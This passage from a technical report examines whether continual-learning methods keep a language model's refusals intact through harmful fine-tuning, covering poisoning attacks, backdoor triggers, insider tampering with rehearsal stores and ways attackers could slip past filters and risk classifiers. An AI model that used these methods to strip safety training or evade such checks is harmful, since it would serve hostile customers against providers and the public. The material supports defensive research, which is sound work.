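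Generalisation can also favour the attacker. Suppose the provider divides the store equally among m categories of harm and the model learns each category separately. An attacker who puts every harmful example into one category opposes only 1/m of the stored refusals, so the refusal rate there is

1/(1 + m × poison ratio)

At a poison ratio of 10 per cent, the refusal rate in the targeted category is 50 per cent with ten categories and 9 per cent with a hundred. The other categories are unaffected, so with ten categories the average refusal rate is 95 per cent. That is higher than the 91 per cent for a model that treats all harmful requests alike, although the attacker has done much more damage in the targeted category.

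For requests unlike anything in the store, r is zero, so the formula gives a refusal rate of zero for any amount of harmful data, given enough training. The model will keep refusing such requests only if it generalises from the stored refusals, which no term in the objective requires.

Existing tests show that a small store can generalise well when no attacker targets its gaps. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored 350 harmful prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection, all of which the original model had refused. With plain replay, their models answered on average at most 2.5 per cent of the harmful requests in each of four other collections. However, the fine-tuning data was harmless, and they state that they did not test adaptive attacks. Alssum and colleagues included harmful data at a poison ratio of 10 per cent. Cutting the store from 250 examples to 50 raised the attack success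 rate with dark experience replay from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent. Their harmful examples came from a general collection, but an attacker could read WildJailbreak and choose languages or topics for which it has few examples.

The model may also memorise a small store. With 5,000 customer examples and equal numbers of new and stored examples in training, each of 250 stored refusals appears 20 times per epoch. A memorised refusal has almost no loss and therefore almost no gradient, so it no longer counteracts the harmful data. The loss on the store would be low even as the model stopped refusing other harmful requests. To notice this, a provider needs to test the model on harmful requests never used in training.

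### What it costs to remember everything

A provider might respond by storing more. Two theoretical papers analyze what a learner needs in order to remember every task in an arbitrary sequence.

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) sets a criterion for each task, such as a loss below a threshold. It defines a learner as optimal if, after every task in any allowed sequence, the learner's parameters meet the criteria for all tasks so far. The learner may carry forward any extra information, including stored data.

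Their first theorem shows that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the solution sets of the allowed tasks, or the overlaps of finitely many of them, include all polytopes (shapes with flat sides) or all tropical hypersurfaces (certain surfaces made of flat pieces). A fast method for every case would therefore also solve a large class of problems with no known fast solution.

The claim about polytopes looks doubtful, at least for the example given, a linear regression in which every prediction must fall within a fixed distance of its target. Each training example contributes two linear inequalities, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy all of them, or show that none exist, in polynomial time.

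Their second theorem concerns memory. Two parameter settings are equivalent if no allowed task passes one and fails the other. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group of equivalent settings that still passes all the tasks so far. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner has perfect memory under three conditions:

- Every candidate setting that it can reconstruct passes all the tasks so far.
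- It never regains a candidate that it has dropped.
- For each group of equivalent settings, some finite series of tasks rules out everything else.

If a single task can always rule out everything else, the first two conditions are unnecessary. Perfect memory here means knowing which solutions remain, and this doesn't require keeping the old data. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that replay approximates perfect memory by storing a rough copy of the earlier tasks, whereas a penalty like EWC's relies on a strong assumption about where the solution sets overlap.

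Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, give a bound in bits. Their learner must sort inputs, each b bits long, into two classes. They measure the richness of a set of possible sorting rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The theorem covers any error ε up to 0.01 and any k, d and b with b at least a constant times log(kd/ε). For each such choice there is a set of rules with VC dimension 2d on which a learner that sees k + 1 tasks once each needs at least on the order of

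kdb/ε bits

to keep its error within ε on every task with 99 per cent probability. This is a bound on memory alone, since the learner may draw unlimited examples and compute for as long as it likes. It holds even though one rule fits every task.

Learning a single task to error ε takes on the order of d/ε examples of b bits each. The bound is therefore roughly the space needed to store a full training set for each task, so in the worst case no summary of the data can use much less memory than storing it all.

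The proof models the problem as communication between three people. Alice sees the first k tasks, Bob sees the last, and Charlie must label one input using only the memory passed to him. In a simplified version, each of Alice's tasks assigns label 1 to a few points in its own region. Bob's task then assigns label 0 to many other points in one randomly chosen region, and Charlie has to tell the two kinds of points apart. Alice doesn't know which region Bob's task will use, so she has to remember her points in all of them. If she sends too little, Bob has to send Charlie a very detailed description of his own points. The last task therefore determines which old details matter after the learner has already compressed them, and an attacker who chooses that task has at least this advantage.

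A learner needs much less memory if it can return to the old tasks. With c passes through the sequence, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, ignoring factors that depend on c and the logarithm of k/ε. For 100 tasks and an error of 0.01, 37 passes reduce the memory to roughly what one task requires. The algorithm combines several rules by majority vote. A learner that must output a single rule from the original set can still need about kdb/(c³ε) bits, up to logarithmic factors.

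These limits restrict a provider less than they seem to, and Chen and colleagues caution that worst-case bounds do not always predict practical difficulty. With k = 100, d = 1,000, b = 100 and ε = 0.01, the one-pass bound is about a billion bits if its constant is 1, while a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters already contains 112 billion bits. A provider can also start every job from the same safety-trained model, so it has only one old task to preserve and still has the data for it.

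Extra memory does not resolve a contradiction. Chen and colleagues assume that one rule fits all the tasks. In the framework of Knoblauch and colleagues, the solution sets of contradictory tasks don't overlap, so no learner is optimal, whatever its memory or computing power. For example, no model can pass a test that requires a loss below 0.69 on both a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt.

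### What the provider can guarantee

Replay has a guarantee like EWC's, which holds for any customer data because the loss on that data is never negative. If the total objective is no higher after training than before, which the provider can check, then

final L_store ≤ initial L_store + (initial L_new)/β

This bound limits the old loss itself, rather than only a penalty that approximates it as in EWC, and it requires no assumption about curvature or how far the parameters move.

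In the refusal example, wholly harmful data has an initial loss of 5.0. At β = 1 the bound is useless, because it allows a loss of 5.0 on the stored refusals, which would mean they were lost. The bound keeps the average refusal probability on the stored prompts above 60 per cent at β = 10 and above 94 per cent at β = 100. At the optimum, the probabilities are 91 and 99 per cent respectively. Stored logits give a usable bound even at a strength of 1. Their penalty starts at zero and cannot end above 5.0, so if all stored refusals move together, the refusal rate stays above 86 per cent. This figure again requires the penalty to sum over the logits rather than average them.

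The provider has to reuse the original store and logits and start every job from the original model, just as it has to keep EWC's penalty centred on the original model. Otherwise, repeated attacks would weaken these bounds.

Like A-GEM's guarantee, this guarantee covers only the average over the stored examples, so one category can take most of the permitted damage. It also doesn't cover requests outside the store. Raising β may make the model refuse too many requests from honest customers. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, plain replay with 150 harmless prompts in the store, even at β = 1, raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmless but alarming-looking requests from 13 to 66 per cent.

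Anyone who has the weights can set β to zero. The optimal refusal rate on the harmful prompts is then zero, and the bound on the old loss becomes infinite because it divides by β.

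## Poisoning experiments on small continual learners

The refusal example shows how hostile data could defeat these methods, but it has only one parameter. Between 2020 and 2023, four research groups attacked real image classifiers with data poisoning, corrupting the training data so that the trained model would misbehave. Their results are early evidence on a little-studied question.

### Who attacked what

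In each experiment, a network learned five to twenty image-classification tasks in a row, and the attacker tampered with later tasks to damage earlier ones. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked EWC. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, attacked EWC and synaptic intelligence. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, added two more methods to those attacked: online EWC, which keeps a single running penalty, and deep generative replay, a form of rehearsal in which a second network imitates the old examples. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, attacked EWC and four other consolidation methods.

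| Study | Images and network | What the attacker had | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues | Handwritten digits; two hidden layers of 400 units | Training data of later tasks and some test images, but not the model | 1% of one, two or four later tasks |
| Han and colleagues | Handwritten digits; network not described | The model, the consolidation method and the data for every task | The whole last task |
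| Liu and Ditzler | Digits, house numbers and small photographs; networks of up to 20 layers | From the model and the old data down to a sample resembling the old data | 1, 3 or 5% of the last two tasks |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Three sets of photographs; an 18-layer network | The model and the last task's data, but not the old data or the method | The whole last task |

In all four studies the defender runs the training and applies the protective method faithfully, so the results apply to fine-tuning run by a provider, not to attackers who fine-tune released weights themselves. Some of the attackers in these studies know more than a typical customer would. Abbasi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights while someone else does the training, as can happen when a company offers to fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

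### Damage to the old tasks

The table gives the network's accuracy (%) on the first task after it had learned all five. "Disguised" examples are images from the new task that look nearly normal and keep their correct labels. "Mislabelled" examples are images from the old task with wrong labels.

| Method and attack | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, hidden mark, ordinary test images (Umer and colleagues) | 97.8 | 98.0 |
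| EWC, hidden mark, half the test images marked (Umer and colleagues) | 97.8 | 68.6 |
| EWC, disguised, whole last task (Han and colleagues) | 90.3 | 60.1 |
| Synaptic intelligence, disguised, whole last task (Han and colleagues) | 91.0 | 51.9 |
| EWC, 5% disguised (Liu and Ditzler) | 63.2 | 55.7 |
| EWC, 5% mislabelled (Liu and Ditzler) | 63.2 | 33.0 |
| Generative replay, 5% disguised (Liu and Ditzler) | 93.3 | 83.4 |
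| Generative replay, 5% mislabelled (Liu and Ditzler) | 93.3 | 16.5 |

Han and colleagues found the clearest failure of consolidation on scrambled digits. After training with EWC and a poisoned last task, the network scored 60.1 per cent on the first task, well below the 80.6 per cent of a network trained on clean data with no protection. When the last task contained random noise instead of poison, the network with EWC scored 86.6 per cent, so most of the damage came from how the attacker aimed the changes. This fits the earlier finding that a diagonal penalty penalizes aimed updates too weakly. Han and colleagues did not train an unprotected network on the poisoned data, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether EWC reduced the damage.

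Their second benchmark, in which each task is a different pair of digits, is much less informative because EWC gave hardly any protection even without an attack. It kept only 43 per cent accuracy on the first task and 13 per cent on the third. The attack lowered the first figure to 38 per cent.

Liu and Ditzler's mislabelled examples are the closest thing in these studies to harmful fine-tuning, because they pair old inputs with new answers. At 1 per cent, they cut the accuracy of generative replay on rotated digits from 93.3 to 49.6 per cent. When the tasks were pairs of digits, 5 per cent left accuracy on the first task at 4.3 per cent. Random guessing among ten digits would give 10 per cent, so the network had learned the wrong answers rather than just forgotten the right ones.

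The replay formula from the refusal example predicts far less damage than occurred. In the last of five tasks, generative replay gives the imitations four fifths of the weight, so the first task's share is about 0.2, while 1 per cent of poison has a weight of 0.002. With these weights, the network should have stayed right about 99 per cent of the time. The gap may arise because the poison consisted of real old images, while the rehearsal used imitations. A network that can tell them apart can fit both, and could then give the poisoned labels on the test, which uses real images.

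Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than consolidation. With 1 per cent of examples mislabelled, EWC did lose less accuracy, falling from 63.2 to 60.8 per cent. But it also learned less, reaching 65.9 per cent on the clean fifth task compared with 94.5 for generative replay, so some of its apparent resistance may be low plasticity. The two methods also ran on different kinds of network.

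Their disguised examples did less harm, and how much depended on what the attacker knew. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, an attacker who had the model lowered EWC's accuracy by 7.5 points. An attacker who did not know the model's architecture lowered it by 3.6 points, and the margins of error overlap with those of the clean result. On small photographs, even 3 per cent of mislabelled examples lowered generative replay's accuracy only from 78.3 to 71.9 per cent.

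### A hidden exception

Umer and colleagues describe their result as forgetting, but their figures suggest a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour when it appears in the input. The network classified ordinary test images from the first task as accurately as before. Its accuracy fell only on images bearing a small grey square that the attacker had also put into the training data, always with a false label. The reported averages imply that the network classified about 85 per cent of these marked images correctly after one poisoned task and about 39 per cent after four. On pairs of digits, a single poisoned task reduced accuracy on marked images to about 54 per cent, close to chance.

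They argue that EWC makes the poisoning worse, because a method designed to preserve what the network has learned will preserve the trigger too. That is plausible, but in all three versions of their attack the poisoning continued into the final task, so they never tested whether the trigger survives later training on clean tasks.

### Damage to every old task

Abbasi and colleagues tried to damage all the old tasks together. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on each old task since the network learned it. For EWC on ten tasks of small photographs, the drop was 5.2 points with a clean last task, 12.2 points with random noise of the same size as the attack, and 29.1 points under the strongest attack. The attacks increased forgetting for all five consolidation methods on all three data sets, though by very different amounts.

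Withholding the old data from the attacker gave no protection. The attacker could recover rough substitutes for it from the model's weights, and the drop was 28 to 29 points whether the attacker used these or the real images. The attacker also didn't need to know which consolidation method the defender had chosen.

The attack was not well hidden, though. Abbasi and colleagues included a "cautious" version meant to get past defenders who check how well the network has learned the new task. Against EWC on the same photographs, it raised the average drop to 24.7 points but also lowered accuracy on the new task from 68.3 to 42.2 per cent. A weaker version kept accuracy on the new task at 58.8 per cent but caused a drop of only 9.5 points. Han and colleagues came much closer to a hidden attack. Accuracy on their new task fell by less than a point, and accuracy on the old tasks they weren't targeting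 fell by an average of 2.0 points, against 1.3 without poison.

Han and colleagues also explain that such an attack can go unnoticed because a trainer who has discarded the old data cannot test the old tasks. A provider that runs safety tests after every job would catch losses like these, but it would probably miss a backdoor like Umer and colleagues' unless a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

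### What image classifiers can settle

Han and colleagues' result on scrambled digits is enough to show that consolidation's protection does not hold in the worst case, because the poisoned last task looked similar to the clean one and was about as easy to learn. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a better one may exist.

None of these experiments measures how a language model would behave. The network that Umer and colleagues attacked has about 480,000 parameters, roughly a fifteen-thousandth of a 7-billion-parameter model, and it learned every task from scratch. Its old skill was choosing among a fixed set of labels, whereas a language model's refusals have to cover new requests. The attacks were also meant to make the network worse at something, while a person who removes refusals usually wants the model to stay as capable as it was.

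### Newer attacks, including on rehearsal

Most early attackers needed the model, the old data or access to several tasks. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) drops all three requirements. Its attacker supplies the data for one task and knows nothing else, which is roughly the position of an ordinary customer. The attacker poisons the data with standard image distortions, such as blur, and leaves the labels unchanged.

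The experiments tested EWC and learning without forgetting. With learning without forgetting, a network learned five two-class tasks in sequence, and the training data for one of the two classes in the third task was distorted. Final accuracy on the earlier classes fell from 62.3 to 43.8 per cent, and accuracy on the classes learned afterwards, from clean data, fell from 63.9 to 50.2 per cent. The same distortion did not harm the other classes when a network was trained on all the tasks at once. EWC was a poor test because its accuracy on the earlier classes was only 11.6 per cent before any attack.

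This attack needs a high proportion of poisoned images. Distorting 80 per cent of the images in the affected classes did much less damage than distorting all of them. Clean stored examples also weaken the attack, because they make the training resemble joint training.

*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) also targets a learner's future training. It describes all earlier poisoning attacks as promoting forgetting, but Pawlak and colleagues had already measured damage to later tasks.

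Rehearsal is vulnerable if an attacker has access to the stored examples. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) considers an insider who controls only which stored examples the trainer replays, and cannot alter data or see the weights. The insider must also keep the mix of classes close to normal, because a monitor checks it. The more damaging version of the attack roughly halved the final accuracy of all four rehearsal methods tested on ten classes of photographs. Plain replay fell from 50.4 to 25.1 per cent, and an extension of dark experience replay from 64.0 to 30.7.

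The cause is uncertain from the reported figures. Each replay batch held 50 examples, so swapping one for an example of another class would shift the class mix by 0.02. In 95 per cent of batches the shift was no more than 0.01. If that figure is right, the class mix hardly changed, and most of the damage probably came from the choice of examples within each class, which the monitor did not check.

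Customers can't access a provider's store of refusals, so this threat comes from staff or intruders unless the provider adds customers' data to the store. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that the store persists between updates, so an attacker who corrupts it once influences all later training.

None of these studies attacked a projection method, so they do not measure how much damage an attacker could do to a real network through curvature or gaps in the store.

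### Defences the researchers tried

Abbasi and colleagues trained EWC at a range of penalty strengths and found that stronger penalties reduced the forgetting only marginally and made the network much worse overall. Pawlak and colleagues found that a stronger penalty mainly shifted the damage from later tasks to earlier ones. Raising the strength tenfold cut the loss on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 but increased the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1.

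Liu and Ditzler tested four filters for detecting unusual training examples. They poisoned 1 per cent of a task and let each filter delete up to 5 per cent of the data. A filter that deletes the images furthest from the centre of their class caught 98.5 per cent of the mislabelled digits but only about 8 per cent of the disguised ones. Deleting images at random would have caught 5 per cent. On photographs, the best filter caught 57.7 per cent of the disguised examples. Liu and Ditzler did not retrain a network on the filtered data, so it is unclear how much accuracy the filters would have saved.

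*On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022) tested rehearsal with a training term that makes the network less sensitive to small changes around its stored examples. Accuracy still fell as the share of mislabelled stored examples grew, but it fell less than without the term. The wrong labels were random, which is a milder test than labels chosen by an attacker.

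Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each task, testing for poison afterwards and restoring the saved weights if the test is positive. Their test measures how much the network's internal activations changed during training. It detected 80 per cent of the simpler attacks, with an overall accuracy of 92.3 per cent, and 60 per cent of the subtler ones, with an overall accuracy of 86.2 per cent. But 92 per cent of the tasks in this evaluation were clean, so a test that never detected poison would have been 92 per cent accurate.

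The first pair of figures implies a false alarm on about 7 per cent of clean tasks. At that rate, if one job in a thousand were hostile, only about one alarm in eighty would be genuine, which would make it hard for a provider to decide which jobs to reject.

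## Continual-learning methods tested on aligned language models

The attacks on image classifiers don't show whether the same methods protect a language model's refusals. Alssum and colleagues tested this by taking the provider's role. They started with LLaMA2-7B before any safety training and trained it on their 10,000 safety examples, so they controlled both the old task and the new one. They then fine-tuned it on a customer's task for three epochs, using LoRA. Their attack success rate is an average over three public sets of harmful requests, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

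### Harmless customer data

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent after training on harmless data, followed by the model's score on the customer's task. Two of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. Refresh learning is a form of rehearsal that makes the model briefly unlearn before each batch, so that it does not memorise the stored examples. MagMax trains the model on both tasks without protection against forgetting, then builds a merged model that keeps the larger of the two tasks' changes to each parameter.

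| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
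| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

The three methods that keep a store of safety examples held the attack success rate below 2 per cent on every task. They mostly reduced performance on the customer's task only slightly. With dark experience replay, the model solved 14 fewer of 500 mathematics problems than with plain fine-tuning, a drop of 2.8 percentage points that could be chance.

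Elastic weight consolidation did much worse. On mathematics, the model learned the task but lost many of its refusals. On programming, it kept most of its refusals but solved less than half as many problems as the unprotected model. The penalty was apparently too weak for mathematics and too strong for programming.

Bach and colleagues found similarly uneven results when they fine-tuned three newer models on four harmless tasks in a row. EWC lowered the attack success rate, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds, from 36.7 to 17.4 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, from 16.6 to 14.1 on Qwen3-4B and from 44.2 to 40.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. They write that EWC worsened safety on Llama, but these figures show a slight improvement. Llama's rate rose only on a second set of harmful requests, from 27.8 to 31.0 per cent, and that increase was smaller than the spread between runs.

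### Harmful examples in the customer's data

Alssum and colleagues next replaced 10 per cent of the customer's examples with harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails, a public collection. On this poisoned data they tested only the three methods that had given the steadiest results on harmless data, and EWC was not one of them. Bach and colleagues used only harmless tasks. Neither experiment therefore tests the prediction that a hostile customer could remove a language model's refusals despite the quadratic penalty. That prediction rests on calculation and on attacks against image classifiers.

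For comparison, Alssum and colleagues added three defences from the safety literature. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data, so it is a form of rehearsal. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data, and pulls the parameters back towards their values at the last switch. SafeLoRA projects parts of the finished update onto the directions in which the aligned model's weights differ from those of a version without safety training.

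| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4 | 72.4 | 35.5 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Dark experience replay | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

Among the continual-learning methods, A-GEM had the largest rise in harmful answers, from 0.9 to 16.6 per cent on mathematics. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the two objectives. The rise could also come from curvature, which A-GEM's rule does not account for, or from harmful requests unlike those in the store. Measuring the loss on the stored refusals after training would help to separate these explanations. If it stayed low, the cause would be gaps in the store.

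The results for learning without forgetting may be unreliable. Its attack success rates with 10 per cent poison are identical to those with clean data on all three tasks, and so are its scores on mathematics and film reviews. Five exact matches are unlikely, so one set of numbers may be a copy of the other. This matters more in light of the next table, which raises the poison ratio on the mathematics task.

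| Method | No poison | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

If the figure of 2.7 is right, imitation of the old model collapses at a poisoning rate between 10 and 20 per cent. If the figure was copied by mistake, the collapse may start much earlier. Either way, a provider that tested the method only on lightly poisoned data could badly misjudge how well it works.

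Rehearsal still worked when harmful examples far outnumbered stored refusals. At a poison ratio of 30 per cent, with 1,500 harmful examples and 250 stored refusals, the model that used dark experience replay answered only one harmful request in twenty. At the default ratio, the method also lowered the rate of harmful answers from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 78.8 to 4.0 per cent on Gemma-2B. For 250 refusals and 500 harmful examples of equal weight, the formula for directly contradictory data predicts that a model trained to the optimum would refuse a third of the time. Even SafeInstr did far better than that, giving harmful answers to only about 6 per cent of requests. The conditions favoured the defender because the harmful examples and stored refusals were about different requests, training was short, and the model started out refusing.

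This evidence counts against the claim that continual-learning methods always fail under harmful fine-tuning. Rehearsal protected against a realistic threat, a customer who downloads a well-known collection of harmful answers and hides it among mathematics problems. But the BeaverTails examples were not written to get around a defence, so the result measures protection only against careless or unsophisticated customers. The model could also have become much less safe in one category of harm without this showing in the reported averages.

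One comparison suggests that defences that work when 30 per cent of the training data is harmful may fail when all of it is. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained five newer models for 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples and no other data. With Lisa as the defence, the models answered between 63 and 69 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 7.1 per cent in the experiment by Alssum and colleagues. The models, the settings and probably the tuning also differed, so the comparison does not show how much harmful data Lisa can withstand. Dark experience replay, which like Lisa relies on repeated training on safety data, has not been tested this way.

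### The price in refused harmless requests

A model can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every prompt, so Alssum and colleagues also measured how often their models refused harmless prompts that sound alarming, and averaged the results over three test sets.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Learning without forgetting | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
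| Dark experience replay | 14.4 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| Lisa | 18.0 | 8.5 | 23.5 |

After training on mathematics, the model that used dark experience replay refused about one in seven harmless prompts. Plain fine-tuning is a poor baseline for this result because that model refused almost nothing, harmful or not. Some of the refusals may come from the original safety training, but the table doesn't include the safety-trained model before it was fine-tuned on the customer's data. The replay buffer probably contributes too, because it holds unsafe prompts with refusals but no harmless prompts with helpful answers, while the original safety data had both in equal numbers.

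Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made the comparison with the starting model, using only harmless tasks. The table gives their results after three tasks in a row, averaged over three task orders, for plain replay (stored answers), logit matching (stored logits) and the two combined. XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-Hard are sets of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | XSTest refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused |
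|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Stored answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Stored logits | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, before fine-tuning | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Stored answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Stored logits | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

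Dark experience replay's stored logits kept each model close to its starting behavior, which on Llama meant refusing three quarters of the harder harmless requests. The method did well for Alssum and colleagues because they had just safety-trained the model whose logits they stored. A provider whose model already behaves well can use it without losing much helpfulness. A provider that wants to make its model safer has to train on written refusals and accept that the model will refuse more honest customers.

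Changing the mix of prompts in the store gives some control over this. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless prompts in Mistral's store from 30 to 50 per cent, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points and the attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points. They tested this on only two task orders. Customers would not notice such side effects from scores on their own tasks, since scores for programming, summarising and science questions were about the same with every method.

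They also examined whether the models kept their "refusal direction", an internal signal for refusing that is estimated by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. With logit matching, Mistral's direction barely moved (its cosine similarity to the original was 0.976), yet the model answered 46.7 per cent of harmful requests. With training on stored answers, the similarity fell to 0.718 and the model answered 1.0 per cent. On Llama, deleting the direction from the activations removed 71 per cent of refusals after logit matching but only 6 per cent after training on stored answers. A provider therefore cannot check safety by confirming that the old direction is intact, and a projection method that preserved this direction could block the changes that made Mistral safer.

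### Several jobs in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran plain fine-tuning and the combined method in all six orders of their three tasks. With plain fine-tuning, the final attack success rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 per cent on Llama and from 57.9 to 76.2 per cent on Mistral, depending only on the order. The science questions were the most damaging task when they came last. Training on them first raised Llama's rate from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent, but the two sequences that ended with them finished at an average of 47.7 per cent.

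Using both stored answers and logits narrowed the range to 0.8–2.1 per cent on Llama and 6.2–8.8 per cent on Mistral, so the order of the tasks hardly mattered. The provider used the same store and the original model's logits throughout, as the bounds on repeated jobs require. An attacker who can submit several jobs would choose the worst order, so the top of each range matters more than its average. All the tasks were harmless, so the experiment does not cover a customer who uses a harmless job to prepare the model for a harmful one.

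### Treating examples differently

The methods described so far apply the same rule to every customer example. Two studies from 2026 instead vary the treatment based on some measure of how dangerous each example is.

Bach and colleagues measure the length of the gradient each example produces and train on the fifth of the data closest to the median length, after discarding examples with unusually high or low loss. Training Qwen2.5 on Dolly examples raised its attack success rate from 2.1 per cent to 12.7 per cent when the examples were chosen at random, 18.4 per cent when they had the highest gradients, and 5.8 per cent when they had moderate ones. Across the four tasks in sequence, choosing moderate gradients reduced the average rate from 36.7 to 10.2 per cent on Qwen2.5 and from 44.2 to 18.3 per cent on Llama-3.1. Choosing the lowest gradients was safer still but lowered task performance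 by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method needs no safety data and adds about 51 per cent to the computation.

They suggest that the high-gradient examples are mostly ones with short answers where the model would have given long ones. Short answers can't be the whole explanation, because film-review classification had the shortest answers of the three tasks in Alssum and colleagues' experiment and did by far the least damage on clean data.

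Filtering by gradient length could also catch crude poisoning. In the refusal example, a harmful answer to a request that the model refuses 99.3 per cent of the time produces a gradient of 0.993 on the refusal logit, close to the maximum of 1, so the filter should reject it. But the filter compares each example with the others in its batch, so if most of the customer's data is harmful, the median example is harmful too and passes. An attacker could also look for damaging examples whose gradients are of ordinary length.

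Goel and colleagues vary how tightly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Their objective is

(1 − β) · loss on the customer's answers + β · divergence from the original model

The divergence compares the two models' predictions on the customer's prompts, so the method is related to learning without forgetting. The weight β rises with a risk score between 0 and 1. The score comes either from a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input before it answers, or from another language model that rates the answers. The table compares the method with a fixed constraint that is strongest on the first few tokens of each answer, which usually determine whether the model refuses. The data was the set of 300 examples that were all harmful.

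| Model | Before | Plain | Fixed constraint | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 97.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 96.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0 | 96.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 96.9 | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7 | 96.9 | 14.0 | 9.1 |

Both constraints prevented nearly all the damage, and the adaptive version beat the fixed one by less than four points on three of the five models. Goel and colleagues say the fixed constraint allows significant degradation, a description that fits the Qwen models better than the others. The fixed constraint's clearest weakness was at high learning rates, where it lost much of its protection on Qwen2.5-3B while the adaptive version did not. A provider can avoid this problem because it sets the learning rate.

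A second experiment used ordinary instructions with between 1 and 9 per cent harmful examples mixed in. Averaged over the five models and five ratios, the attack success rate was 83 per cent with plain fine-tuning, 7.4 per cent with the fixed constraint and 3.9 per cent with the adaptive one, at similar quality on the customer's task. The figures for the two constraints need independent replication because, for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the adaptive score is exactly 4.00 points below the fixed one in 14 of 15 comparisons. Separate measurements on a few hundred prompts would almost never produce this pattern.

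Bach and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty on divergence, which had little effect. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5 was 33.5 per cent with the penalty and 36.7 without it, and on Llama-3.1 it was 43.6 with the penalty and 44.2 without it. The difference in data probably explains the contrast, since such a penalty, like learning without forgetting, is better suited to prompts that the old model would refuse.

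The adaptive version also depends on the risk score. In the refusal example, using the divergence that Goel and colleagues chose, a model trained on harmful answers to its own refused prompts would settle at a refusal probability of 95 per cent with β at 0.9, 75 per cent at 0.5 and 1.6 per cent at 0.1, whatever the poison ratio. Their classifier ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 90 per cent of the time, which is good accuracy on data that nobody has chosen to fool it. A hostile customer has every reason to search for harmful examples that the classifier scores as safe, because the method constrains training on those examples the least.

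### Safety data that resembles the customer's data

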